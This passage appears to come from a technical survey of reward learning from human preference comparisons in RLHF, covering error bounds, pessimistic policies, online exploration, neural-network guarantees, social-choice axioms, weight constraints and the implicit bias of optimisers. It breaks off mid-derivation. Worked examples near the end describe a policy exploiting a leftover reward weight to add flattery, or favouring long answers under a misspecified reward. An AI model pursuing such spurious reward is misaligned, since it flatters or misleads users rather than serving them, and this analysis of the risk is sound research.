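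Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features, and $C$ is a constant. The lemma doesn't specify $C$, so the formula can be used to compare two situations but not to calculate how many comparisons are needed. The left side measures the error in the weights with the semi-norm from the previous section, which ignores directions that no comparison covers. A small positive $\lambda$ makes errors in those directions count a little. Only the limit $B$ restricts those errors, which is why the bound includes the term $\lambda B^2$. If the comparisons cover every direction, $\lambda$ can be zero and the term disappears.

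The factor $\gamma$ falls from about 0.197 at $LB=1$ to about 0.0067 at $LB=5$. Because $\gamma^2$ multiplies $n$ in the leading term, keeping that term the same size takes roughly 870 times as many comparisons at $LB=5$ as at $LB=1$.

The cause is the flat tail of the logistic curve. Its slope at a score difference $z$ is $1/(2+e^{-z}+e^{z})$, which is a quarter at zero and falls quickly on both sides. Suppose people judge a pair 1,000 times. The worse item wins about 269 times if the true gap is 1, and about 250 times if it is 1.1. With a gap of 5 it wins about 7 times, and with a gap of 5.1 about 6 times, so it is hard to tell those two gaps apart from the choices. In the proof, the smallest slope determines how sharply the loss must rise as the weights move away from their true values. If the loss rises slowly, random noise in the answers can move its minimum far from those values.

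The lemma and its proof give different values for $\gamma$. If each score lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, two scores can differ by as much as $2LB$, so the proof uses $2LB$ in the exponents. With that change, $\gamma$ is 0.105 at $LB=1$ and 0.000045 at $LB=5$, and the ratio rises from 870 to more than five million. The lemma's formula would be correct if $L$ bounded the feature differences instead of the features.

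Both ratios compare guarantees, not actual errors. Estimating a single gap to a given accuracy takes only about 30 times as many repeated choices at a gap of 5 as at a gap of 1, because lopsided choices are also less noisy. The proof counts this factor of 30 twice because it combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible slope. Similarly, when annotators rank several responses, the guarantee for fitting the whole ranking looks worse than the one for splitting it into pairs, as InstructGPT did. Yet Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the whole ranking is more accurate with enough data, and they suspect that its guarantee depends more heavily on the number of responses only because their analysis is loose.

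### When the true reward lies outside the bound

The lemma assumes that the true weights obey the limit $B$, so a designer cannot improve the guarantee just by choosing a smaller $B$. A smaller $B$ does not change the annotators' preferences. If they agree on some kind of pair 99% of the time, the true gap is about 4.6, and no model with $LB$ below 2.3 can represent it.

When a reward has several features, a limit that is too tight can change the ranking as well as shrink the weights. Take a reward with true weights (4, 1), and suppose half the comparisons are between options that differ by one unit in the first feature only, and half between options that differ by one unit in the second only. With unlimited data and no limit, the fit recovers (4, 1). If the L2 norm may not exceed 1, the best fit is about (0.91, 0.42), which weights the first feature only about twice as heavily as the second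 instead of four times. A change that gains one unit of the first feature and loses three of the second then raises the true reward by $4-3=1$ but lowers the fitted reward by about $0.4$, so a policy that maximizes the fitted reward would avoid this change even though it is an improvement.

This distortion happens because the loss flattens out at large gaps in reward. Once the first weight is fairly large, raising it further barely improves the fit, so the best fit uses the rest of what the bound allows to raise the second weight. More data cannot correct the distortion.

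### A greedy policy that more data does not fix

Even when the true weights obey the limit, a small error on the left side of the lemma does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four actions and two features that matter. The true weights are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every action, and its weight of 0.9 only makes the weights sum to zero.)

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
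|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ against $a_1$, one against $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | one against $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Nearly all the data compare $a_1$ with $a_2$, which differ only in the second feature. The only information about the first feature comes from one comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The worse action, $a_2$, wins that comparison with probability 27%. When it does, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, which ranks $a_1$ above $a_4$. The greedy policy then takes $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues use conservative probabilities to prove an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size. With a very large sample, the figure is close to 0.27.

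Tightening a norm bound would not correct the ranking here, because any positive weight on the first feature, however small, ranks $a_1$ above $a_4$. Under a KL penalty, though, a smaller weight would move the policy less far towards the wrong action.

The example is contrived, since few developers would use all but one of their comparisons on the same pair, but real comparisons may also cover some directions thinly. If the comparisons covered every direction in fixed proportions, the greedy policy would improve with more data too.

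### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to choose the policy that looks best under the least favourable reward that the data still allow. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit $\hat w$ and compute $\Sigma$.
2. Collect every weight vector that obeys the original limits and lies within the lemma's error bound of $\hat w$. With high probability, this set contains the true weights.
3. Value each policy by the lowest average reward that any vector in the set gives it.
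4. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

For a linear reward, the third step has a simple formula. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and let $\rho$ be the right side of the lemma. The pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)\cdot \hat w \;-\; \rho\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|_2 .$$

The penalty is large when the policy's features differ from the reference vector $v$ in directions that the comparisons rarely cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. Without a reference vector, a feature that is the same for every response would add a huge penalty, even though it can't affect any choice.

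In the four-action example, $a_3$ has zero features and can serve as the reference. Action $a_4$ differs from it only in the well-covered second feature, so its penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The penalty on $a_1$ doesn't shrink, because only one comparison involves the first feature, however large $n$ is. With little data the pessimistic policy picks $a_3$ and loses 0.1, and with more data it picks $a_4$.

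In general, the guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best policy, but not those of every policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than a constant factor across this family of problems. Their proof uses hard cases with $B=1$, so it does not show that the guarantee must weaken exponentially as $B$ grows.

The assumed bound also affects the pessimistic policy, because the penalty contains $1/\gamma$. Raising the assumed $LB$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the main part of the penalty by about 30 under the printed formula, and the policy may then choose only the responses best covered by the data. If the assumed value is too small, the confidence set is narrow and may not contain the true weights, so the policy is less cautious than the data justify.

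The third step fails for a neural reward model because the model's score isn't linear in its weights. The lowest value over the set has no such formula, and searching the weights of a large network for the least favourable reward would take a great deal of computation. Zhu and colleagues note that the algorithm may not be directly implementable in this case and point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning. They also read their analysis as a justification for InstructGPT's penalty on moving away from the original policy, though the two penalties are only partly alike. A KL penalty grows with distance from the reference policy whether or not the comparisons cover the new responses, whereas the pessimistic penalty depends on what people compared. If the developer freezes the network and fits only the reward head, the linear formula applies again.

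### Collecting comparisons during training

The comparisons so far were fixed in advance, whereas in online RLHF the developer generates new responses with the current policy and asks people to compare them. This should help with gaps in coverage, but the bounds for online methods also grew exponentially with the range of the true reward, $R_{\max}$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this growth to a step that converts errors in preference probabilities into errors in reward by dividing by the slope of the logistic curve. At a reward gap of 10, this multiplies the error by about 22,000.

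Rewards often have a large range in practice. For example, if a question has one correct answer and everyone prefers it, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data only if that answer's reward is much higher than the others'. Clipping the learned reward doesn't reduce $R_{\max}$, because $R_{\max}$ is a property of the true reward.

Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential growth reflects a real weakness in how earlier algorithms choose pairs. Some compare each new response with one from the original reference model. Suppose the reference response has reward 0, the current policy's response 6 and the best response 8. Against the reference, the current response wins 99.75% of the time and the best response 99.97%, so people would need to judge a great many pairs to tell which is better. If people compare the two directly, the best response wins 88% of the time.

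The SE-POPO algorithm differs from earlier methods in two ways. Earlier methods encourage exploration with a bonus for reward functions under which some policy could score very highly. SE-POPO bases the bonus on the predicted probability of beating a comparison policy, so the bonus can't grow with the reward. It also keeps the comparison policy fixed only within each training interval. The first comparison policy is the reference model, and each later one is the policy produced by the previous interval.

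The proof uses the fact that if a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, its shortfall from the best possible reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability. This factor grows linearly with $R_{\max}$ rather than exponentially. The opponent may start out far too weak for this to apply, but each interval still raises its reward by a roughly constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ intervals are enough.

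The resulting number of comparisons grows as $R_{\max}^7$, so doubling the range multiplies it by 128. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ for every $R$ between about 1.2 and 21. The theorem therefore answers an open question from Xie and colleagues in 2024 about how the number of comparisons grows for very large ranges, but it does not show that SE-POPO needs fewer comparisons at ordinary ones. It also assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one, that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and that the best policy is not too far from the reference. An appendix relaxes the linearity assumption.

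Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human judges. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. After three rounds, the win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO (an earlier exploration method) and 72.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. The differences are small, and SE-POPO's responses were slightly longer than DPO's on a public benchmark. The tested version leaves out part of the bonus because sampling for it was too slow.

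A separate test with plain DPO compared the choices of opponent more directly. After three rounds, the win rate over the base model was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the original model. This agrees with the theory, although the effect is again modest.

### Guarantees for neural networks

Zhu and colleagues extended their lemma to rewards that are nonlinear in the weights, but the extension contains an error term that does not shrink with more data. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring error in the reward function rather than in the weights, since networks with different weights can compute the same function.

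A learned reward model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the gap between the true reward and the best reward the model can represent, and it falls as a neural network grows. Estimation error comes from fitting a finite sample, and it rises with the network's size. A linear model with few features has little estimation error, but collecting more data does not reduce its approximation error.

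Luo and colleagues balance the two for a true reward that is bounded and smooth. If the input has $d$ dimensions and $s$ measures smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives the reward has), the squared reward error falls as $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The greedy policy's loss falls more slowly, as the cube root of that rate. With $d=10$ and $s=2$, halving the guaranteed loss takes about two million times as much data, compared with four times for the pessimistic linear policy. With thousands of input dimensions, the guaranteed loss barely falls as data grows. Neural reward models evidently do better than the guarantee in practice, presumably because real rewards have more structure than smoothness.

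Clear preferences make it easier to pick the best response but harder to estimate how much better it is. Luo and colleagues assume that few prompts have a best response that wins only narrowly. This improves the rate, and in the extreme case halving the loss takes 128 times as much data instead of two million times as much. But large reward gaps also put the comparisons on the flat part of the logistic curve. Luo and colleagues' error bound divides by the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood, which under Bradley–Terry is the same slope that $\gamma$ measures, so the bound grows as the curve flattens.

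Luo and colleagues ran simulations with ten inputs, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons, using networks 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep. The policy's loss first fell and then rose as the networks grew, but it was nearly flat over a broad region around the minimum, so the exact size mattered little there. Under the theory, depth should grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, which would be 128 layers here even before the constants are included. The experiment supports the trade-off between the two errors but not this rule for depth. In another test, they made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons close to coin flips, and the loss rose as that share increased.

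*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) applies the linear analysis to extremely wide neural networks. Training barely moves any individual weight in such a network, so the output is nearly a linear function of the change in the weights. The slopes of the output with respect to the weights, taken at their starting values, serve as the fixed features that the linear analysis needs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the measure of similarity between inputs that these features define. The method penalises the squared distance from the starting weights and chooses pairs of responses online, matching the one that looks best with another that is promising but uncertain.

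| Analysis | Assumed true reward | Data | Policy's guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, linear and pessimistic | Linear in the given features | Fixed, covering the best policy | Falls as $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Luo and colleagues, deep | Bounded and smooth | Fixed, covering all actions | Falls as $n^{-s/(3d+6s)}$, faster with clear preferences |
| Verma and colleagues, linearised | Between −1 and 1, and compatible with the NTK | Chosen online over $n$ rounds | Average falls as $\tilde d/\sqrt{n}$ |

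The effective dimension $\tilde d$ is roughly the number of directions of the fixed features that matter for the data. The guarantee is useful only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. The logistic function's flat tail matters here too, because the bound divides by the function's smallest slope. Verma and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, so the gap between two rewards is at most 2 and the slope is at least 0.105. With rewards between −5 and 5, the slope could be as small as 0.000045.

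None of these analyses describes a reward model built by training every layer of a language model. Luo and colleagues assume that training finds the best-fitting network, which nobody can verify for a large model. Verma and colleagues study a network so wide that its features hardly change during training, but the main reason to train all the layers is to learn new features.

### Linear rewards that cannot express the truth

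All the linear guarantees above assume that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward. Suppose people prefer medium-length answers, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for lengths 1, 2 and 3, but the model's only feature is length. If annotators compare only short answers with medium ones, the fitted weight is 1. The model then predicts that long answers beat medium ones 73% of the time, when the true figure is 27%, and the policy learns to write long answers. Capping the weight at 0.1 still ranks long answers highest. Adding squared length as a feature would fix the problem if annotators also compared some long answers, since a weight of 4 on length and −1 on squared length reproduces the true reward up to a constant.

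Comparing two responses to the same prompt protects against errors that depend only on the prompt, because these are the same for both responses and cancel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when this makes pairs better than individual scores. When a model is fitted to individual scores, its features are also used to fit the prompt's contribution, which may distort the weights.

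Subtracting one score from another can also discard useful information. Suppose two responses have feature values of 10 and 10.1, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If there is no prompt effect, a single score determines the weight to within about 0.1, but the difference between the scores determines it only to within about 14. Lee and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, neither fitting individual scores nor fitting differences is always better. Their data are numerical scores, so the result applies to people's choices only by analogy. When people give only choices, the developer has no individual scores to fit.

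Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider an agent that must infer a hidden state, such as what a user wants, and then computes features from its guess. They bound the error in the reward weights by three terms. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people supply more. The other two come from the inaccurate guesses and from the regularisation that stabilises the fit. Neither shrinks with more comparisons, so errors in the features do not cancel out.

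A linear reward can fail when annotators' preferences differ, even if each annotator's preferences are exactly linear. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward learning by the standards of social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences. It shows that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it violate basic axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies two of the axioms at issue for the best-fitting linear reward. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking if the majority's choices on all pairs form one consistent ranking.

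Unanimity can fail, meaning that the model can prefer B even when every annotator prefers A. In one example, three quarters of the annotators have weights (3, −1) on two features, one quarter have (−1, 3), and everyone answers without error. Half the comparisons differ by 1 in the first feature only, and 75% of the answers favour more of it, so the fitted weight is 1.1. The other half differ by 0.5 in the second feature only, and 75% of the answers favour less of it. Because the difference is half as large, the fitted weight is −2.2. If A exceeds B by 1 in both features, every annotator values the difference at +2 and prefers A, but the model values it at −1.1 and prefers B. The model would still prefer B if one comparison in a hundred were between A and B. This happens because the choices show which option each annotator prefers but not how strongly, and the model treats disagreement between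 the two groups as noise in a single opinion.

An L2 bound of 0.5 would change these weights to about (0.41, −0.29) and rank A first again, but in the earlier example a tight bound made the ranking worse. In both cases the bound changes the trade-off between features, with no mathematical guarantee that the new one is better.

Ge and colleagues respond by changing the rule instead of the size of the weights, adapting a voting rule to the linear setting so that it satisfies the axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a linear programming method. Its rankings violated the two axioms less often than those of the linear Bradley–Terry fit, on both synthetic and real preferences. How to run it efficiently with many responses remains an open question.

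## Starting values and weight constraints worked through

An example small enough to solve by hand shows that the shape of a bound, like its size, can change the trade-off between features. A linear reward model scores a chatbot's answers on accuracy and brevity, and a person compares two pairs of answers. In one pair she prefers the answer that is one unit more accurate and one unit less brief, so the feature difference is (1, −1). In the other pair the answers are equally accurate and she prefers the one that is a unit briefer, so the feature difference is (0, 1). With a weight of $w_1$ on accuracy and $w_2$ on brevity, the logistic loss is

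$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \log\big(1+e^{-(w_1-w_2)}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{-w_2}\big).$$

If she makes no errors, her choices show only that $w_1 > w_2 > 0$.

### Separable data

The weights (2, 1) put both preferred answers ahead by 1. Statisticians call comparisons separable if some weight vector orders all of them correctly, as (2, 1) does here. Multiplying these weights by $t$ makes both gaps equal to $t$ and the loss equal to $2\log(1+e^{-t})$. The loss is 0.63 at $t=1$ and 0.013 at $t=5$, and it keeps falling as $t$ grows without reaching zero, so no finite weights minimise it. Fang and colleagues' survey describes the same problem when every item has its own score, where an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score.

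Separable data are common when a model has many features. If the feature differences are linearly independent, some set of weights makes every gap equal to 1. A reward head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can therefore order up to 4,096 such comparisons perfectly, including any that annotators mislabelled. The problem goes away when annotators disagree about the same pair. If nine people in ten had made each of the choices above and one had made the opposite choice, both fitted gaps would equal $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and the weights would be (4.4, 2.2).

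### Three bounds and two policies

A designer can limit the weights to size 1 with a box constraint (each weight between −1 and 1), an L2 bound (Euclidean length at most 1) or an L1 bound (absolute values summing to at most 1), and each gives a different fit.

In the box, raising $w_1$ always lowers the loss, so $w_1 = 1$. The gaps are then $1-w_2$ and $w_2$. They add up to 1, and the loss is lowest when they are equal, so the fit is (1, 0.5).

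The other two bounds are easier to work through using the direction in which the loss falls fastest. This is $(p,\ q-p)$, where $p=\sigma(w_2-w_1)$ and $q=\sigma(-w_2)$ are the probabilities the model gives to the choices the person did not make. At the best point on the L2 circle, this direction must point straight outwards, since otherwise a move along the circle would lower the loss. At (0.961, 0.276), $p$ is 0.335 and $q$ is 0.431, so the direction is (0.335, 0.096). The brevity part is 0.287 times the accuracy part in both the point and the direction, so (0.961, 0.276) is the fit under the L2 bound.

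Under the L1 bound, the two weights have a fixed total. At (1, 0), $p$ is 0.269 and $q$ is 0.5, so the loss falls at a rate of 0.269 per unit of accuracy weight and 0.231 per unit of brevity weight. Moving weight from accuracy to brevity would raise the loss, so the fitted weights are (1, 0).

Now let the policy choose between a thorough answer with features (1, 0) and a short answer with features (0.6, 1). The thorough answer scores higher only if the accuracy weight is more than 2.5 times the brevity weight.

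| Bound of 1 | Fitted weights | Thorough answer | Short answer | Greedy policy chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.10 | Short |
| L2 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.85 | Thorough |
| L1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 | Thorough |

With a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, the box fit multiplies the odds of the short answer by 2.7, whereas the L2 fit multiplies the odds of the thorough answer by about 3 and the L1 fit by 55. The person's choices are consistent with accuracy weights both above and below 2.5 times the brevity weight, so they don't show which policy is right, and the answer the policy favors depends on the shape of the bound.

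The three fits agree more closely as the designer loosens the bound. The box fit gives a ratio of exactly 2:1 at every size. The L2 ratio falls from 3.5 at a bound of 1 to 2.09 at 10 and 2.01 at 100. The L1 fit gives brevity no weight until the bound reaches about 1.1. Its ratio is 2.23 at 10 and 2.02 at 100. The greedy policy switches to the short answer at an L2 bound of about 2.4 and an L1 bound of about 5.5.

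They converge on 2:1 because, once the gaps are large, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the smaller gap. Each fit then makes the smaller gap as large as its bound allows, which here means making the gaps equal under all three bounds. With other data, the three bounds can lead to different ratios. A single comparison with a feature difference of (3, 1) gives weights of (1, 1) in the box, (0.95, 0.32) in the L2 ball and (1, 0) in the L1 ball, and loosening the bounds does not change these ratios.

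### Ways to enforce a bound

*Projection* moves the weights to the nearest allowed point after every training step. In the box, this means resetting any weight above 1 to 1. Training continues after the accuracy weight reaches its limit, so the brevity weight can adjust to that limit and settle at 0.5. With a convex loss and suitable step sizes, projection reaches the constrained fits in the table.

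*Clipping once at the end* uses the same operation, but the other weight can't adjust because training is over. Suppose an unbounded fit stops at (4, 2). Clipping gives (1, 1), which changes the trade-off from 2:1 to 1:1. The two answers in the person's first comparison now have the same score, although the unclipped model scored the right one 2 higher. The result also depends on when training stops, since stopping at (1.2, 0.6) would give (1, 0.6) after clipping.

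*Rescaling* divides all the weights by the same number, which leaves the trade-off and the greedy policy unchanged. Dividing (4, 2) by its largest entry, 4, gives (1, 0.5) and reduces the predicted probability of each choice from 88% to 62%. The rescaled weights match the box fit only because that fit also has a ratio of 2:1. Rescaling (4, 2) to an L2 length of 1 gives (0.89, 0.45), whereas the L2-bounded fit gives (0.96, 0.28).

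*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* keeps each weight in [−1, 1] before rescaling, and its linear program requires every preferred item to score at least 0.0001 higher than the alternative. The program has no objective, so any weights that meet the constraints are a solution. In the example, the solutions include (0.0002, 0.0001), (1, 0.0001) and (1, 0.9999), which have ratios of about 2:1, 10,000:1 and 1:1. Rescaling preserves the ratio of whichever solution the solver returns.

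The box helps choose the next comparison there. For each pair whose order is still in doubt, the method measures the range of score differences across the remaining solutions. For the thorough and short answers, the difference runs from about −0.6 to 0.4, so asking the person to compare them would be informative. Without a bound on the weights, the range would be infinite for every pair still in doubt, so the method could not use it to rank the pairs.

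*Reparameterisation* expresses each weight as a function whose values always stay within the allowed set. With $w_j = \tanh(v_j)$, the algorithm can change $v_j$ freely while $w_j$ stays between −1 and 1. The gradient for $v_j$ includes a factor of $1-w_j^2$, which is 0.19 at a weight of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. The accuracy weight therefore approaches 1 ever more slowly and never reaches it. A weight that starts near its limit may also hardly move, even if a different value would fit the data better.

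A softmax, which exponentiates each $v_j$ and divides by the total, keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Fitting through a softmax would drive the example's weights towards (1, 0), as the L1 bound does. Applying a softmax to weights that are already fitted instead turns the differences between them into ratios. It turns (2, 1) into (0.73, 0.27), a ratio of 2.7, and (4, 2) into (0.88, 0.12), a ratio of 7.4. Both resulting pairs give the thorough answer the higher reward, although the original weights give it to the short one.

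Shen and colleagues' method averages over plausible weights on the simplex. Simulated users preferred its outputs to those of a baseline that fits weights with an L2 penalty and then applies a softmax. Another baseline, with signed weights and an L1 bound, often did better than their method, but it also combined the language models differently, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the bound alone.

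*An L2 penalty* adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss. In the example, $\lambda \approx 0.35$ gives the same weights as the L2 bound of 1, and every other bound has a matching penalty. The matching $\lambda$ depends on the amount of data. If ten people make each of the person's two choices, the loss is ten times as large but the penalty is the same, so the weights grow to about (3.5, 1.5). The ratio of the first weight to the second is then below 2.5, so the greedy policy switches to the short answer. A fixed L2 bound of 1 would still give (0.96, 0.28). If the developer averages the loss over comparisons instead of summing it, the weights under the penalty also stay the same when the data is copied this way.

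### Units

A box has a clear meaning only if the features have comparable units. Suppose the developer measures accuracy on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The feature difference in the first comparison becomes (10, −1). An unbounded fit would divide the accuracy weight by 10, but in the box both weights now rise to 1. These weights are equivalent to (10, 1) in the original units, so the thorough answer now beats the short one by 10 to 7, which reverses the ranking the box gave before the change of unit.

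Developers can avoid this by standardising, which means subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Shen and colleagues do this with averages and standard deviations from a separate set of examples. Only the division affects comparisons. If each weight is then limited to [−1, 1], a change of one standard deviation in any feature can change the reward by at most 1. The choice of examples still matters, because if accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.1 among them, dividing by it brings back the factor of ten.

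### Starting values in a linear model

The logistic loss of a linear model is convex. Along any direction $v$, its curvature is

$$v^\top \nabla^2\mathcal{L}(w)\, v = \sum_i \sigma'(w\cdot\psi_i)\,(v\cdot\psi_i)^2 \ge 0,$$

because the slope $\sigma'$ of the logistic function is always positive. There are therefore no poor local minima for training to get stuck in, and gradient descent with a small enough step approaches the lowest possible loss from any start.

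Minimizing the loss may not determine every weight. Suppose we add a third feature, flattery, and the two answers in each pair flatter the user equally. The feature differences are now (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of these vectors to the weights, so the flattery weight never changes. If it starts at 0.8, it stays at 0.8 while the loss falls towards zero. The reward model then adds 0.8 to the policy's reward for every unit of flattery, so an answer with ten units gets 8 points unrelated to the person's choices. The same applies to any weighted combination of features that has the same value for both answers in every pair.

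The methods for controlling the weights treat this leftover value differently.

| Method, with flattery starting at 0.8 unless stated | Final flattery weight |
|---|---|
| No bound | 0.8 |
| No bound, starting at zero | 0 |
| L2 penalty | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Projection onto an L2 or L1 ball | Shrinks to or towards 0 once the bound takes effect |
| Projection onto the box [−1, 1] | 0.8 |
| Clipping to [−1, 1] at the end | 0.8 |
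| Rescaling (4, 2, 0.8) by its largest entry | 0.2 |

Under an L2 or L1 bound, weight on flattery uses up part of a shared limit without improving the fit. A box gives each weight its own limit, so reducing the flattery weight leaves no more room for the others. Under an L2 penalty, each step multiplies the flattery weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, the weight becomes 100 times smaller in about 460 steps.

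Starting the flattery weight at zero is usually safer, but it still assumes that users don't care about flattery. If they dislike it, a zero weight gives the policy no incentive to avoid it.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* fits some of its linear rewards without a penalty, running each fit from five random starts and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Repeating the fit cannot identify a weight that the data don't determine, because every value of that weight gives the same loss. If the data are separable, the run with the lowest loss may just be the one whose weights grew the most.

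### Drift towards the largest margin

On separable data the weights grow forever, but their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot\psi_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

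where $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$ and usually stays bounded. The vector $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. Gradient descent moves towards it because a comparison's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{gap}}$. A comparison with a gap of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a gap of 10, so training mostly widens the smallest gaps.

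In the two-feature example, $\hat w$ is (2, 1). With a learning rate of 1, the weights are about (12, 5.8) after a thousand steps and (25.8, 12.7) after a million. Between those points, the ratio of the weights falls only from 2.07 to 2.03, while the loss falls from about 0.005 to 0.000005. Soudry and colleagues show that the error in direction usually shrinks only as $1/\log t$.

The early steps can produce a different policy. The weights start at zero, where the model gives every choice a probability of 50%, so the first step follows the sum of the feature differences, (1, 0). With a learning rate of 1, the weights are (1.20, 0.27) after three steps and (2.75, 1.11) after ten. The greedy policy chooses the thorough answer for the first nine steps and the short answer from the tenth.

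Soudry and colleagues' result holds for any starting weights, but it concerns only the direction of the weights, so it is consistent with the flattery weight staying at 0.8. After a million steps, 0.8 is only 3% of the accuracy weight and so has little effect on the direction. The policy still earns 0.8 per unit of flattery, however, and can pursue it if flattery is easy to add.

Growing weights also raise the loss on any held-out comparison that the model gets wrong. Suppose another person prefers the thorough answer to the short one. The loss on that comparison is 1.3 after a thousand steps and 2.5 after a million, although the model's ranking has not changed. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the length of its last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Its validation loss rose from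 0.52 to 1.18, even though its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They therefore recommend using the validation error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

This advice suits a classifier, which uses only the order of its scores. With a reward model, larger scores also move the policy further under a KL penalty, so the rising loss is a useful warning of overconfidence. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study problems with many features, where the labels follow a logistic model. In this setting, stopping early gives well-calibrated probabilities, whereas training to convergence makes the expected loss on new data infinite. Even if only accuracy matters, a model that fits every training label, noise included, needs exponentially many examples, while early stopping needs only polynomially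 many.

Early stopping has an effect similar to an L2 bound. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues bound how far the early-stopped and L2-bounded fits can differ in length and angle. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) prove that as training continues and the bound loosens, the two fits converge to the same direction if either direction has a limit. Before then, they can choose different answers. In the example, the L2-bounded fit switches to the short answer at a length of 2.4, while gradient descent still chooses the thorough answer at that length.

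Ji and colleagues' result covers any convex loss that falls strictly towards zero, but the weights may not converge to the maximum-margin direction. If the loss fell as $1/z$ for large gaps $z$, the ratio of the weights in the example would settle at about 2.2:1 instead of 2:1, because comparisons with large gaps would keep more of their influence.

The optimiser also affects the direction. Adam, the basis of most optimisers for language models, scales its steps so that each weight moves at a similar speed, whatever the size of its gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam drifts towards the largest margin for weights in a box rather than for weights of a fixed length. Adam and gradient descent approach the same direction in the main example, but with the single feature difference of (3, 1), gradient descent approaches a weight ratio of 3:1 and Adam approaches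 1:1. This result assumes that every step uses all the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) finds that with one example per step, the direction depends on the dataset and can match that of gradient descent. The direction is therefore hard to predict for a reward model trained with Adam on small batches.

### Starting values in a neural model

A neural reward model can usually fit the same comparisons in many ways, and the start helps to select one even when the data vary along every feature involved. Suppose a person prefers an answer that is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the alternative. The feature difference is (1, 1), and a linear model that starts at zero gives the two features equal weight. Now replace each weight by the product of two trainable numbers:

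$$R = a_1u_1\,(\text{accuracy}) + a_2u_2\,(\text{length}).$$

Let $a_1$ and $u_1$ start at 1, and let $a_2$ and $u_2$ start at 0.1. The gradient for each number is proportional to its partner, so in the limit of small steps all four grow by the same factor, and the accuracy weight stays 100 times the length weight throughout training. If the starting values were swapped, training on the same comparison would give length 100 times the weight of accuracy. A small L2 penalty on the four numbers would not change the ratio in either case, because it shrinks them all by the same factor. Soudry and colleagues note that nonlinear networks have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions and expect further biases in training to select among them.

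In a language model, most of the start comes from pretraining, but the reward head is usually new. For a comparison between a preferred response A and a rejected response B, let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the hidden states and $z = w\cdot(h_A-h_B)$ the score gap. The gradients are

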